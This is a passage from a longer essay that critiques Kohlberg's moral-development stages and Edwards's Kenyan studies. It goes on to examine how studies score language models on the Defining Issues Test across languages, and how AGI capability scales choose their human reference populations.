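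Kohlberg revived the idea in his 1958 doctorate at the University of Chicago. He told boys aged 10 to 16 short stories in which two values conflict, and asked what the person in the story should do and why. In the best-known story, a man called Heinz cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg sorted the boys' reasons into six stages, grouped into three levels, and paid little attention to whether they said yes or no.

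| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A reason someone might give about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment, obeying the powerful | He shouldn't steal, because he will go to prison |
| Pre-conventional | 2 | Meeting one's own needs, fair exchange | He should, because he needs her and she would do it for him |
| Conventional | 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of family and neighbours | He should, because a good husband looks after his wife |
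| Conventional | 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping the social order | He shouldn't, because society would collapse if everyone stole |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Individual rights, and rules that a whole society could agree to | He should, because her right to live outweighs a right to property, and the law ought to reflect that |
| Post-conventional | 6 | Self-chosen principles that apply to everyone | He should, and would have to do the same for a stranger |

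The three levels closely match the "pre-customary, customary, and reflective" morality that the American philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts described in 1908. Kohlberg called stage 5 the "official" morality of the American government and constitution, which resembles the way Tylor's Europeans put their own nations at one end of the series, but he did not think that most Americans reasoned this way. Edwards notes that stages 5 and 6 are extremely rare outside highly educated groups, both in the United States and elsewhere. The top of Kohlberg's scale, like Camper's Apollo, was an ideal that one civilisation had produced and that few of its members met.

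Kohlberg claimed that children in every society pass through the stages in the same order without skipping any, though they may stop at different points. In early studies, interviewers found the higher stages among town children in Turkey, Taiwan, Mexico, England and the United States, but not in isolated villages in Turkey, British Honduras and the Bahamas. In 1971 Kohlberg explained the difference by "a mild doctrine of social evolutionism", and named Hobhouse as its source. He argued that people's moral reasoning develops further in societies with more complex institutions.

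This explanation attributes the difference to circumstances rather than anything inborn, so a village child who grew up in Istanbul could be expected to reach a higher stage than one who stayed in the village. Article 22 of the League's Covenant similarly blamed circumstances for a people's low rank, and it too still ranked them low.

### Students and village leaders in Kenya

Edwards tested the explanation in Kenya in 1972 and 1973. She interviewed 52 students at the University of Nairobi, 35 of them Africans and 17 of Indian or Pakistani descent. She then trained seven students as interviewers but did not teach them the stages, so that the theory could not influence their translations. In the December holidays they went home and interviewed 36 adults whom their neighbours respected for good advice, along with 25 secondary school pupils. The adults ranged from farmers who had never been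 to school to college-educated teachers, and half were over 48.

Three of the four stories were Kohlberg's, adapted for Kenya. John Whiting, the anthropologist who directed the research unit, supplied the idea for the fourth. In it, Daniel's brother has paid for Daniel's schooling. Years later the brother has an accident and cannot work, and Daniel can afford school fees for only one child, his own son or his brother's. People of every background took an interest in this story and asked for time to think about it.

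| Group | Stage 2 or below | Between 2 and 3 | Stage 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Stage 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University students (52) | 2 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| Community leaders (36) | 6 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Secondary pupils (25) | 10 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen of the students, or 31 per cent, used some stage 4 reasoning, compared with four of the leaders, or 11 per cent. The leaders were mostly decades older, so they had had more time to develop, and other people came to them for moral guidance. Of the four leaders who used stage 4, one was a primary school teacher. The other three, a bank officer, a company secretary and a businessman, had all studied in England. None of the eleven leaders without schooling used it.

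Edwards argued that the reason lay in the scoring manual, where the definitions of stages 3 and 4 assume different kinds of society. At stage 3, punishment should reform the wrongdoer and repair his relations with the victim. At stage 4, a crime is an offence against society, and the criminal owes society a debt. Under the customary law of the Kipsigis, a people of western Kenya, a killer's clan paid blood money to the victim's clan, which restored peace between groups that had to go on living side by side. A city of strangers cannot settle killings this way and needs police, courts and a fixed code. The villagers lacked stage 4 because they had little use for it. Edwards concluded that people should not treat the stages as achievements in which "higher" is necessarily better.

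Her evidence fits that conclusion but does not prove it. The groups were small, her assistants chose the leaders, and schooling and office work went together so closely that she could not separate their effects. Perhaps Western-style schools simply teach people to give general reasons to an interviewer. Either way, the difference between the groups came from their life experience, and we can learn little from the leaders' low marks about how well they advised their neighbours.

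In the second Kenyan study, *Social Roles and Moral Reasoning* (1981), Harkness, Edwards and Super interviewed twelve Kipsigis men in Kokwet, a farming community of 54 households. Six were leaders, whom people often asked to settle disputes. The other six were similar in age, schooling, religion and wealth, but nobody sought them out. When asked to name the most respected and honest people in Kokwet, the men named each leader 5.1 times on average and each of the others 0.5 times.

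The leaders scored higher than their counterparts in five of the six pairs, and men whose neighbours had named them more often tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). Kohlberg's scale had therefore measured something that the people of Kokwet themselves valued. The two groups mostly reached the same verdicts but gave different reasons. One leader said that children obey willingly when an order is fair, while one of the other men said that a boy should hand over his money because his father is "a big person".

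None of the twelve reached stage 5 or 6, and only four used any stage 4 reasoning. Scores ranged from 257 to 321, on a scale where 300 means pure stage 3. Harkness and colleagues argued that stages 5 and 6 presuppose a fixed code of law and a government separate from the people who govern, neither of which Kokwet used to settle its quarrels. In their view, the upper stages describe in abstract form how Western law and government developed.

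Some answers made sense only to people who knew the place. All twelve men thought that stealing from a shop was worse than tricking a trusting old man out of the same amount. In a village where nobody leaves, neighbours can press a cheat to repay the money, whereas theft breaks the trust that everyone depends on. An outsider might rank the two the other way. When a man said that a father "must educate" his son, he meant that the father must pay the school fees. A scorer who did not know this could read it as a general remark about bringing up children and assign it a different stage.

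One leader's answer counts in Kohlberg's favour. He said that cattle raids on neighbouring peoples had once been blessed, but that stealing from a member of your own tribe is a sin even if he is your enemy. For the people who lost the cattle, a principle that protects everyone is plainly better, whichever society thought of it. Societies that profess such a principle do not always follow it. The British, for example, had taken Kipsigis land for European farms. But a critic can hold that Kohlberg's scale was modelled on Western states and still think that some of the principles at its top are right.

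### What holds across cultures

In 1985 the American psychologist John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. The lower stages appeared almost everywhere and in the expected order. Stage 5 was rare in all populations and missing from traditional village societies. In 2007 John Gibbs and colleagues, Snarey among them, reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries that used a simpler questionnaire, and again found that people moved through the early stages in the same order. The questionnaire stops at stage 4, because Gibbs had long argued that the last two stages are reflections about morality and depend more on education than on growing up.

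Ten years after Edwards's first paper, her *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"* (1985) defended the method to anthropologists, who mostly distrusted it. Her best evidence came from Papua New Guinea, where Ann Tietjen and Lawrence Walker had interviewed 22 men in two coastal villages. They found the same pattern as in Kokwet, with more stage 3 reasoning among the leaders and more stage 2 among the rest. The villages had no contact with Kokwet and almost nothing in common with it. Unlike Morgan's periods, the lower part of the scale therefore seems to describe something real about how people learn to think beyond their own interests.

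Edwards also described where the scoring went wrong. On Israeli kibbutzim (collective farms), people gave communal reasons that scorers at first placed at stage 4 but that belonged at stage 5 on a fuller reading. Kohlberg defined the top stages by justice between individuals, so the manual gave little credit for a subtle understanding of what a son, a brother or a wife owes. Edwards thought people in many non-Western societies might well understand such duties better than Americans do. She believed researchers could fix the manual by collecting more arguments from more places, with anthropologists to explain them. Others had begun to write better stories for the test. In Taiwan, Benjamin Lee asked people whether a dutiful son should testify against a father who had spied for the communists.

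Kohlberg conceded several points. He accepted in 1983 that development beyond a certain point happens in "soft" stages, and he and his colleagues dropped stage 6 from the scoring manual because they had found almost nobody who reasoned that way. He also denied that a stage measures a person's worth. He claimed only that some forms of reasoning resolve conflicts more adequately than others, and a kind person may reason badly.

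This denial deserves to be taken seriously, since it separates Kohlberg from Morton and Brigham, but it is hard to reconcile with what he had written about societies. If higher stages of reasoning are more adequate, and a society's complexity determines how high a stage its members reach, then some societies produce better moral reasoners than others. Kohlberg and his colleagues said in 1983 that comparing the moral worth of cultures made no sense, but anyone who accepted his 1971 explanation could still make that comparison.

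Kohlberg and his followers used the scale in schools and prisons, where they held discussions meant to move people up a stage. No government used Kohlberg scores to justify ruling another people.

### The Defining Issues Test

A Kohlberg interview takes a long time and needs a trained scorer. In the 1970s Rest, at the University of Minnesota, replaced it with a questionnaire called the Defining Issues Test. It presents a dilemma such as Heinz's and then twelve considerations that might bear on it. Most correspond to a particular Kohlberg stage, though the respondent does not know which. A few are meaningless but sound impressive, to identify people who choose whatever sounds clever. The respondent decides what the person in the story should do, rates all twelve considerations, and ranks the four that matter most.

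Only the ranking goes into the main score. The first choice earns 40 points, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 10, and each choice's points go to the stage it represents. Suppose someone's four choices belong to stages 5, 4, 6 and 3, in that order. The post-conventional score, or P-score, adds up the points for stages 5 and 6:

P = 40 + 20 = 60

The other 40 points go to stage 4 (30 points) and stage 3 (10 points). If the person had ranked the stage 4 item first and the stage 5 item second, the P-score would have dropped to 50. The person's decision about Heinz does not affect the score.

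In surveys, junior high school pupils score about 20 on the test, senior high school pupils about 30, college students and average adults between 40 and 46, and graduate students between 53 and 63. Of the groups that Rest compared, doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science scored highest, and they had spent years studying the theories on which stages 5 and 6 are modelled. The group that represents the top of the scale is therefore a profession trained largely by Western universities, and most Americans score well below it.

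Rest later grouped stages 2 and 3 together as "personal interests", which treats concern for one's own advantage and concern for the people one is close to as the same kind of thinking. An elder from Kokwet in Kenya who ranked family unity and mutual help above everything else could get a P-score of 0 and a personal interests score of 100. The researchers who later tested language models in several languages described the personal interests score as a measure of "self-centered moral reasoning", which is close to the opposite of what the elders were saying.

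### GPT-4 takes the test

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to know whether language models could reason about ethics, since no fixed set of values would suit every user. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023), they used five of Rest's dilemmas and wrote four new ones, partly to cover more cultures and partly because models might have seen the old ones in training. In one new dilemma, Rajesh takes a job in a small town in northern India where all the families near his school are strict vegetarians, and a landlord offers him a room on condition that he eats meat only in secret. The researchers gave each model every dilemma in 48 versions, with the answers and considerations in different orders, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

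They tested seven models, all long since replaced. GPT-4 scored 55.68, within the range for graduate students. GPT-3, the oldest, scored 29.84 and often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content. The others mostly scored in or slightly above the range for college students and ordinary adults. On two of the nine dilemmas, no model did better than chance.

Ranking the statements at random would give an average score of about 31, because three or four of the twelve represent stage 5 or 6. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 was incapable of moral reasoning. Yet its score was also typical of a senior high school pupil, and nobody would conclude the same about a 17-year-old. A score in this range can reflect either ordinary teenage reasoning or no moral reasoning at all.

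Comparing the P-scores of language models and graduate students has the same weakness that Bender found in the claims about GPT-4 and examinations. Several hundred studies had related P-scores to people's age, education and conduct, but nobody had related them to anything a language model does. Tanmay and colleagues warned readers not to take the numbers at face value. They also asked whether models should replace lawyers and judges if they one day outscored them.

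### The test in six languages

A year later the same four researchers published a follow-up, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). They translated the nine dilemmas with Google's software, had native speakers check most of the translations, and gave them to three models. They translated the models' replies back into English before scoring them. The table gives the average P-scores.

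| Language of the test | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | Not tested |

Khandelwal and colleagues reported that the models' moral reasoning was "substantially inferior for Hindi and Swahili". This result describes the models, not people who speak those languages. But a list of languages ranked by moral reasoning, with English at or near the top and Swahili and Hindi at the bottom, is close to the ranking a Victorian would have drawn up. They had chosen Hindi and Swahili partly to represent "traditional value-based cultures", and the P-score gives no credit for respecting tradition. A low score in those languages could therefore mean either that the model failed to understand the dilemma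 or that it understood the dilemma and put family or custom first.

Khandelwal and colleagues favoured the first explanation, and much in their results supports it. Llama 2 Chat sometimes replied in English to questions in Swahili. They left Hindi out for that model because Hindi text took up too much of its context window, and they dropped Arabic for every model because two models' replies were cut off.

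ChatGPT's score in Hindi is less reliable than it looks. It gave no usable answer to one dilemma, and the reported average of 25.6 matches the result of counting that dilemma as zero. The average over the eight dilemmas it did answer is 28.8. Sullivan's officials at St. Louis made a similar mistake when they recorded a runner who stopped at the tape as slow. For five of the eight answered dilemmas, the score is an exact multiple of ten. Each individual answer scores a multiple of ten, but an average of 48 answers rarely does, so these figures probably come from very few readable replies.

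GPT-4, which could read Hindi, scored on average 13 points lower in Hindi than in English. About four-fifths of the drop came from three of Rest's original dilemmas: Heinz, a student occupation in protest at the Vietnam War, and a headmaster who wants to close a school newspaper. GPT-4 scored slightly higher in Hindi on the story of Rajesh and on a new one about which of two friends should be first author of a scientific article. If it had understood Hindi badly, it should have lost points on every dilemma. If Hindi had led it to more traditional values, its score would probably have fallen on the story of Rajesh and his neighbours. One possible reason for the pattern is that GPT-4 had read a great deal of English commentary on Heinz, a textbook case for fifty years, and could draw on it less easily in Hindi. A test with only new dilemmas would help to settle this.

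Two further checks would separate language from values. Researchers could have a model retell each dilemma in its own words to see whether it had understood, and could let it read the story in Hindi but answer in English. If the model had misread the story, its Hindi could fairly be called inferior. Researchers would also need Hindi-speaking adults to take the Hindi version, because Khandelwal and colleagues compared GPT-4's Hindi score with ranges that Rest had published for people in general. If Hindi speakers also averaged 42, GPT-4's 42 would show that it reasoned much like its users. Calling its reasoning inferior would then require Kohlberg's belief that the later stages are better, which is the point in dispute.

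Later studies support the explanation based on language data. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) tested five models in five languages and found that good training data in poorly served languages improved the models' moral reasoning, while corrupted data in those languages damaged it in other languages too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models from several families generally did best in English and worse in Arabic and Hindi, even on questions that people had written in those languages, so poor translation cannot be the whole cause. Moral reasoning could be unreliable even in languages that a model's developer listed as supported. Newer tests also reuse the old dilemmas. The first 16 scenarios in UniMoral, a multilingual collection described in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), come from Kohlberg's interview, Rest's test and a related one.

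*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) notes that Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies tend to prioritise autonomy and individual rights, and that studies disagree about how well models reproduce the moral codes of other societies. Several studies reviewed in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) found that models reproduce the dominant Western norms of their training texts.

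Defining "Hindi values" and marking models against them would be the wrong response to this. Cecilia Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture*, criticises psychologists who divide the world into cultures of rights and cultures of duties. She cites an analysis of research since 1980 that found the differences between the two supposed types to be neither large nor systematic. Children in the United States worry about obedience and other people's welfare, and people everywhere resist some of their own society's customs. A woman in Uttar Pradesh who asks a chatbot whether she must obey her father-in-law may want to hear about her rights, and a benchmark built on the assumption that she doesn't would also rank her by her culture.

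Developers should respond differently depending on the explanation. If a model misunderstands Hindi, they should train it on more and better Hindi text. If it understands Hindi and gives more weight to duties to relatives, training it to raise its P-score would teach it to discount considerations that some of its users care about.

### Thirteen models near the top

In the most thorough recent study, *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used free answers instead of the questionnaire. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem, in which a person can save several lives by sacrificing one. They asked each question in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. An AI grader then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

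The graders put 55 per cent of the answers at stage 5 and 31 per cent at stage 6, 86 per cent in all. Kasat and colleagues compare this with a human distribution in which about 20 per cent of people reason at those stages and half at stage 4. Model size had little effect. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), averaged 5.17, and the highest-scoring one, with about 235 billion, averaged 6.00. The three ways of asking made no significant difference.

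Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". Developers train models on the preferences of human or AI raters, who tend to favour answers that mention dignity, rights and universal principles. The models would therefore learn the vocabulary of the top stages without going through anything like the development Kohlberg described. As evidence, they point out that each model scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma, whereas people vary. Some models also gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices the researchers judged to fit stage 3 or 4, with the largest gaps in mid-sized models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout.

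The finding that models write in the language of the top stages is well supported, since three graders from different companies agreed closely, with average scores between 5.35 and 5.47. The explanation is plausible but less secure, and two of the arguments for it fit poorly with Kohlberg's theory. He expected a person's stage to shape all of that person's moral reasoning, so he would have predicted a steady score across dilemmas for a mature adult. He also held that a stage describes the reasons for a choice, not the choice itself. In Kokwet, men at different stages gave the same verdicts. It is therefore unclear what a "stage 3 choice" would be.

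Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the argument may be circular. The definitions of stages 5 and 6 closely resemble what developers reward, and the graders had been trained in the same way as the models they graded. As a partial check, the researchers compared the other models with one trained mainly for programming, which had presumably received less moral feedback. They reported that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower. Its average of 5.33 was below that of one general-purpose model from the same company, but above the 5.00 of another of similar size.

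The human side of the comparison is weaker still. For its human distribution, the paper cites the general literature and the Moral Machine experiment of 2018, in which visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare. That experiment did not place anyone at a Kohlberg stage. The figure of about 5 per cent of people at stage 6 is also odd, given that Kohlberg's own group stopped scoring that stage because they rarely found it. Nobody gave the six dilemmas to people and had the same graders mark their answers, so the comparison between 86 and 20 per cent shows only roughly how far the models differ from people.

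In an earlier study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 35 on the Defining Issues Test in English and 29 in Chinese, which its testers interpreted as somewhere between self-preservation and social convention. When Kasat and colleagues tested the same model, its free answers averaged stage 5.33. People usually do better on the Defining Issues Test than in Kohlberg's interview, because recognising a principled argument is easier than producing one, but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on it. Two tests based on the same theory thus placed the model near the bottom and near the top of the scale, so the stage assigned to it depends at least partly on the method.

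Other researchers already treat high scores as good news. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) describes common chatbots as having seemingly reached Kohlberg's highest levels, though it adds that there is no guarantee that a model will choose the better option. Compared with the Kenyan results, this would place a chatbot two or three stages above the men whom the people of Kokwet trusted most. On that reading, the test would repeat the old ranking, with village elders again near the bottom and a machine now at the top.

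The people of Kokwet instead judged a leader by his conduct. He kept his standing only if he acted as he spoke, and his neighbours stopped asking for him if he used his position to enrich himself. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar test for models, using pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer points to the wrong action, to see whether a model follows that answer or chooses the right action. Such a test would measure what a model does, regardless of whether its reasons sounded like a constitution or a proverb.

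Guidelines written for grading models by Kohlberg's stages could also be used to grade people. *EMNLP* (Educator-role Moral and Normative Large Language Models Profiling, 2025) includes a guideline for sorting answers to teachers' dilemmas into the six stages. For now it applies only to models playing teachers, but a school authority could use it on real applicants with hardly any changes. A Kenyan teacher who wrote that she would first talk to the pupil's family, to restore good relations, would probably be marked at stage 3. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) describes a conflict between Kohlberg's higher stages, which favour principles that hold beyond any one group, and loyalty and authority, which tie people to particular communities and roles. A teacher has to do justice to both, but a grader who knows only the stages will reward only the appeal to general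 principles.

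## Whose ability counts as "human level" on AI capability scales

Kasat and colleagues could compare models with people only roughly, because nobody had given both the same dilemmas. Researchers who want to say when AI has reached "human level" need a closer comparison, so they build scales that cover both people and machines. They then have to choose a reference population, the people whose performance defines the levels. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a claim such as "better than the average human" leaves out who the reference population is, which tasks were chosen, and under what conditions people attempted them. Three recent proposals state their reference population. One uses a well-educated adult, another uses adults who finished secondary school, and the third uses everyone alive.

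### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers built from about a century of test results. When people who did well on one test also tended to do well on another, the researchers treated both tests as measures of one ability, such as working memory.

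Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, then new, scored 57. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The general-knowledge part shows most clearly what kind of adult they had in mind.

| Area (2 points each) | What earns full points |
|---|---|
| Common sense | Over 85% on a test of everyday physical know-how and over 80% on a test of moral judgement |
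| Science | The top mark in two of physics, chemistry and biology |
| Social science | The top mark in two of psychology, microeconomics, macroeconomics, human geography and comparative government |
| History | The top mark in two of European, US, world and art history |
| Culture | Current affairs (1 point) and popular culture (1 point) |

The marks in the middle three rows come from Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school pupils take after university-level courses. The top mark often puts a pupil in about the top fifth of those who sat the exam. So in chemistry or history, the well-educated adult is in practice an able American teenager who has just finished the course. The syllabuses include material from other parts of the world, and the sample questions cover the Benin Bronzes and Iran's Guardian Council. But two subjects are enough for full points, so a system could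 get them knowing only European and American history.

The culture questions are narrower. In one the tester asks who is president of the United States, and in another whether the American economy has been in recession. For popular culture, the tester plays "White Christmas" up to "I'm dreaming of a white" and asks for the next word. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves label these examples US-centric, and acknowledge that their examples in general are specific to English and not culturally agnostic.

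Questions like these recall the US Army's question about Crisco, but they decide only 2 points in 100 and are used to grade a machine. Current models probably lose few points on them, because developers train the models on a great deal of American text. The questions matter more to what counts as "general". A system that matched a well-educated Tanzanian in every way but knew only Swahili would fail most of these tests as written. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures, which would help, but somebody would still have to decide whether a system must pass every version or only one.

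They also set the pass marks without first giving the whole set of tests to a sample of well-educated adults. They explain that 100 points means mastery of everything tested, not just a college degree. Perhaps no living person would get 100.

### Adults who finished secondary school

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that earlier attempts, including one based on the well-educated adult, lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes giving AI systems and a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. For each of ten mental faculties, such as attention, reasoning and social cognition, it would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms.

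Their sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which they equate with an American high-school degree. They want it to be wide enough to capture the full range of human ability. They also want to know how systems will do in real situations, which call for knowledge and skills that people fully develop only as adults and usually sharpen at school.

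The schooling requirement changes the result. Suppose that 60 of every 100 adults finished secondary school, and that a system outscores 70 of the 100 on a school-like task, including all 40 who did not finish and 30 of the 60 who did. The system is at the 70th percentile of all adults, but only at the 50th percentile of the sample that Burnell and colleagues propose. Their choice therefore makes "human level" harder to claim, which is an advantage when a company is grading its own product.

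Requiring people in the human sample to have schooling could make a system look better than it is on tasks that people learn outside school. Eleven of the village and town leaders whom Edwards interviewed in Kenya had never been to school, and their neighbours went to them for advice. A sample without such people would leave out some of those best at settling a quarrel over land. Many real situations call for schooling, but that is a weak reason for the requirement when testing social cognition, which Burnell and colleagues define partly as the ability to respond appropriately in social situations. People in Kokwet and in California may disagree about what is appropriate, so a percentile means little until the testers have settled whose answer counts as right.

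They do not specify which country or countries the sample should represent. But their framework is more open on language than the earlier definition. A system can show reading comprehension in any one language, so the system that knew only Swahili would pass this part. Further languages count as knowledge.

The list of faculties raises a similar problem. One of the ten is "executive functions", which covers planning, self-restraint and switching between ideas. In the supplement to a paper in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give executive functions as an example of a concept that may be more valid in some cultures than in others, and concede that "all taxonomies are culture-laden". Burnell and colleagues describe their list as a starting point. They have not yet reported results from a human sample, and the profiles they print are of three imaginary systems.

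### Levels based on how many people can answer

The *Nature* paper began as a preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Zhou and colleagues point out that a percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the questions are, so adding harder questions lowers every model's score. They rate the questions instead, using 18 rubrics they wrote, one for each kind of demand that a question can make.

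| Kind of demand | The scales |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; spotting relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does not know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; customary everyday knowledge |
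| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is; how long it takes |

Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three sample questions per level. GPT-4o applied all 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. The figure does not change when someone tests another model, which is an advantage over a leaderboard.

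The scales do depend on people, however. Zhou and colleagues first thought of the levels of knowledge as elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using attainment figures such as those from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, they judged that about a tenth as many people could answer questions at each level as at the level below. They then applied this tenfold step to all 18 scales as a rule of thumb.

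They also state the rule exactly, using random groups of 10 people for level 1, 100 for level 2, 1,000 for level 3 and so on. A question belongs to the lowest level at which at least 95 per cent of groups include someone who answers correctly. The paper has "highest" instead of "lowest", but this must be a slip. If groups of ten almost always include someone who can answer, so do groups of a thousand, and there would be no highest level.

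If a share *p* of the population can answer, the chance that *n* random people all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The number of people needed is therefore the smallest *n* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving this for each group size gives the share of people who can answer a question at each level.

| Level | Random people needed | Share of the population who can answer |
|---|---|---|
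| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 2 to 10 | About 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 11 to 100 | About 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 101 to 1,000 | About 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 1,001 to 10,000 | About 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 | 10,001 to 100,000 | About 0.003% to 0.03% |

One of the paper's own examples fits the rule badly. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person tested has to predict where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule, fewer than one person in 300 could solve it, yet most children can by about the age of five. A plausible rating from an expert or GPT-4o can therefore be several levels away from what people can do.

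Five of the co-authors rated 900 question-and-rubric pairs to check GPT-4o's ratings, with three rating each pair. They agreed well overall, but least on knowledge of the social sciences and humanities. When they met to settle their differences, they found that some came from their different cultures, especially on the knowledge scales. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus. This shows that GPT-4o can apply the rubrics much as the five researchers would, but not how a farmer in Bolivia would do on the questions.

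### How the same question changes level

Suppose that 30 per cent of the people in one country can answer a question. Nine random people are enough for a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds, so the question is at level 1. In another country only 10 per cent can answer the same question, so it takes 29 people and the question is at level 2. A model that answers it has met a demand of level 2 by the second country's standard but only level 1 by the first's.

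A follow-up paper, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), replaces these whole levels with a continuous scale. It calculates a question's level as the logarithm of √10/*p*. This is close to the logarithm of the number of people needed, because that number is about 3/*p* and √10 is about 3.2. On this scale, the question moves from 1.02 to 1.5. Elsewhere the paper drops the √10, which gives 0.52 and 1.0. Either way, the question moves just under half a level. A whole level takes a tenfold difference between populations, so the original rule's jump from 1 to 2 exaggerates the change.

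Differences of ten times or more are common for everyday knowledge, which Zhou and colleagues describe as what most people in a given society pick up from daily life and the media. Imagine three questions, each of which 90 per cent of people in one country can answer and nobody elsewhere can. Present population figures give these levels:

| Country where 90% know the answer | Level with that country as reference | Level with the world as reference |
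|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 |
| Kenya | 1 | 3 |
| Samoa | 1 | Above 5 |

If the reference population is the whole world, a question that nearly every Samoan but hardly anyone else can answer rates as harder than most graduate-level science. This does not place Samoans low on the scale, and a model that answered correctly would get credit for a rare achievement. But a developer whose model failed the question would have no reason to worry, since so few people could answer it, while a Samoan user would think the model ignorant. In practice a language model assigns the levels by reading the rubric, so the rating might be lower than the arithmetic requires.

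### Asking language models about everyone else

The rule in the preprint refers only to "individuals" and does not specify where they live. Romero and colleagues use the world's population as the reference. They object that AI researchers usually compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the team started from five existing collections of test results.

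| Source | Who took the test |
|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9 to 14, in up to 57 countries and school systems |
| ICAR, an online reasoning test | Nearly 97,000 people in the original sample, about three-quarters of them in the United States |
| UK Biobank | More than 168,000 British adults, recruited at ages 40 to 69 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain |

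They then asked language models to estimate how everyone else would have done. One PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to his pace length, and asks for a certain man's walking speed. In the PISA sample, 19 per cent got it right. The researchers gave the model the question, this percentage and a description of the pupils, and asked for the probability that a random person in the world in 2025 would succeed, taking into account age, health, access to education, forgetting and similar factors. They put such questions to five models, including GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek v3.1, in 27 wordings each.

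No one can check the models' estimates for the world, because the true figure is unknown. Romero and colleagues therefore tested the method on a smaller extrapolation. They gave the models the success rate of one group in a sample, such as men, younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate of the whole sample, which the researchers knew. The table compares the models' estimates with the simple assumption that the whole sample did exactly as well as the group.

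| Test | Average error, five models | Correlation with true rates, five models | Average error, no model | Correlation, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 6.8 points | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | 0.76 to 0.83 | Not given | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 12.9 points | 0.83 |

On ICAR the models clearly helped, and the best reduced the error by more than half. On TIMSS, where the groups were countries, two of the five models were slightly more accurate than the method without a model, and three were less accurate. All five were worse at ranking the questions by difficulty. The comparison is not exact, because the figures without a model are averages over countries, while the models' figures appear to pool all their answers. Even so, Romero and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the method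 gives low errors and maintains the ranking of success rates. Their conclusion holds for ICAR, where most of the people tested were students in one country.

Their breakdown of TIMSS shows that the method fails for some countries. In one cluster, which includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the models' estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the true rates. In the other, which includes Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, no better than chance. The average error was similar in both, at 13.8 and 15.1 points. The researchers attribute the difference in correlation to cultural distance from the models' training data. Finland fits this explanation poorly unless culture includes the school curriculum, which the researchers suggest the models misjudged in countries like Finland.

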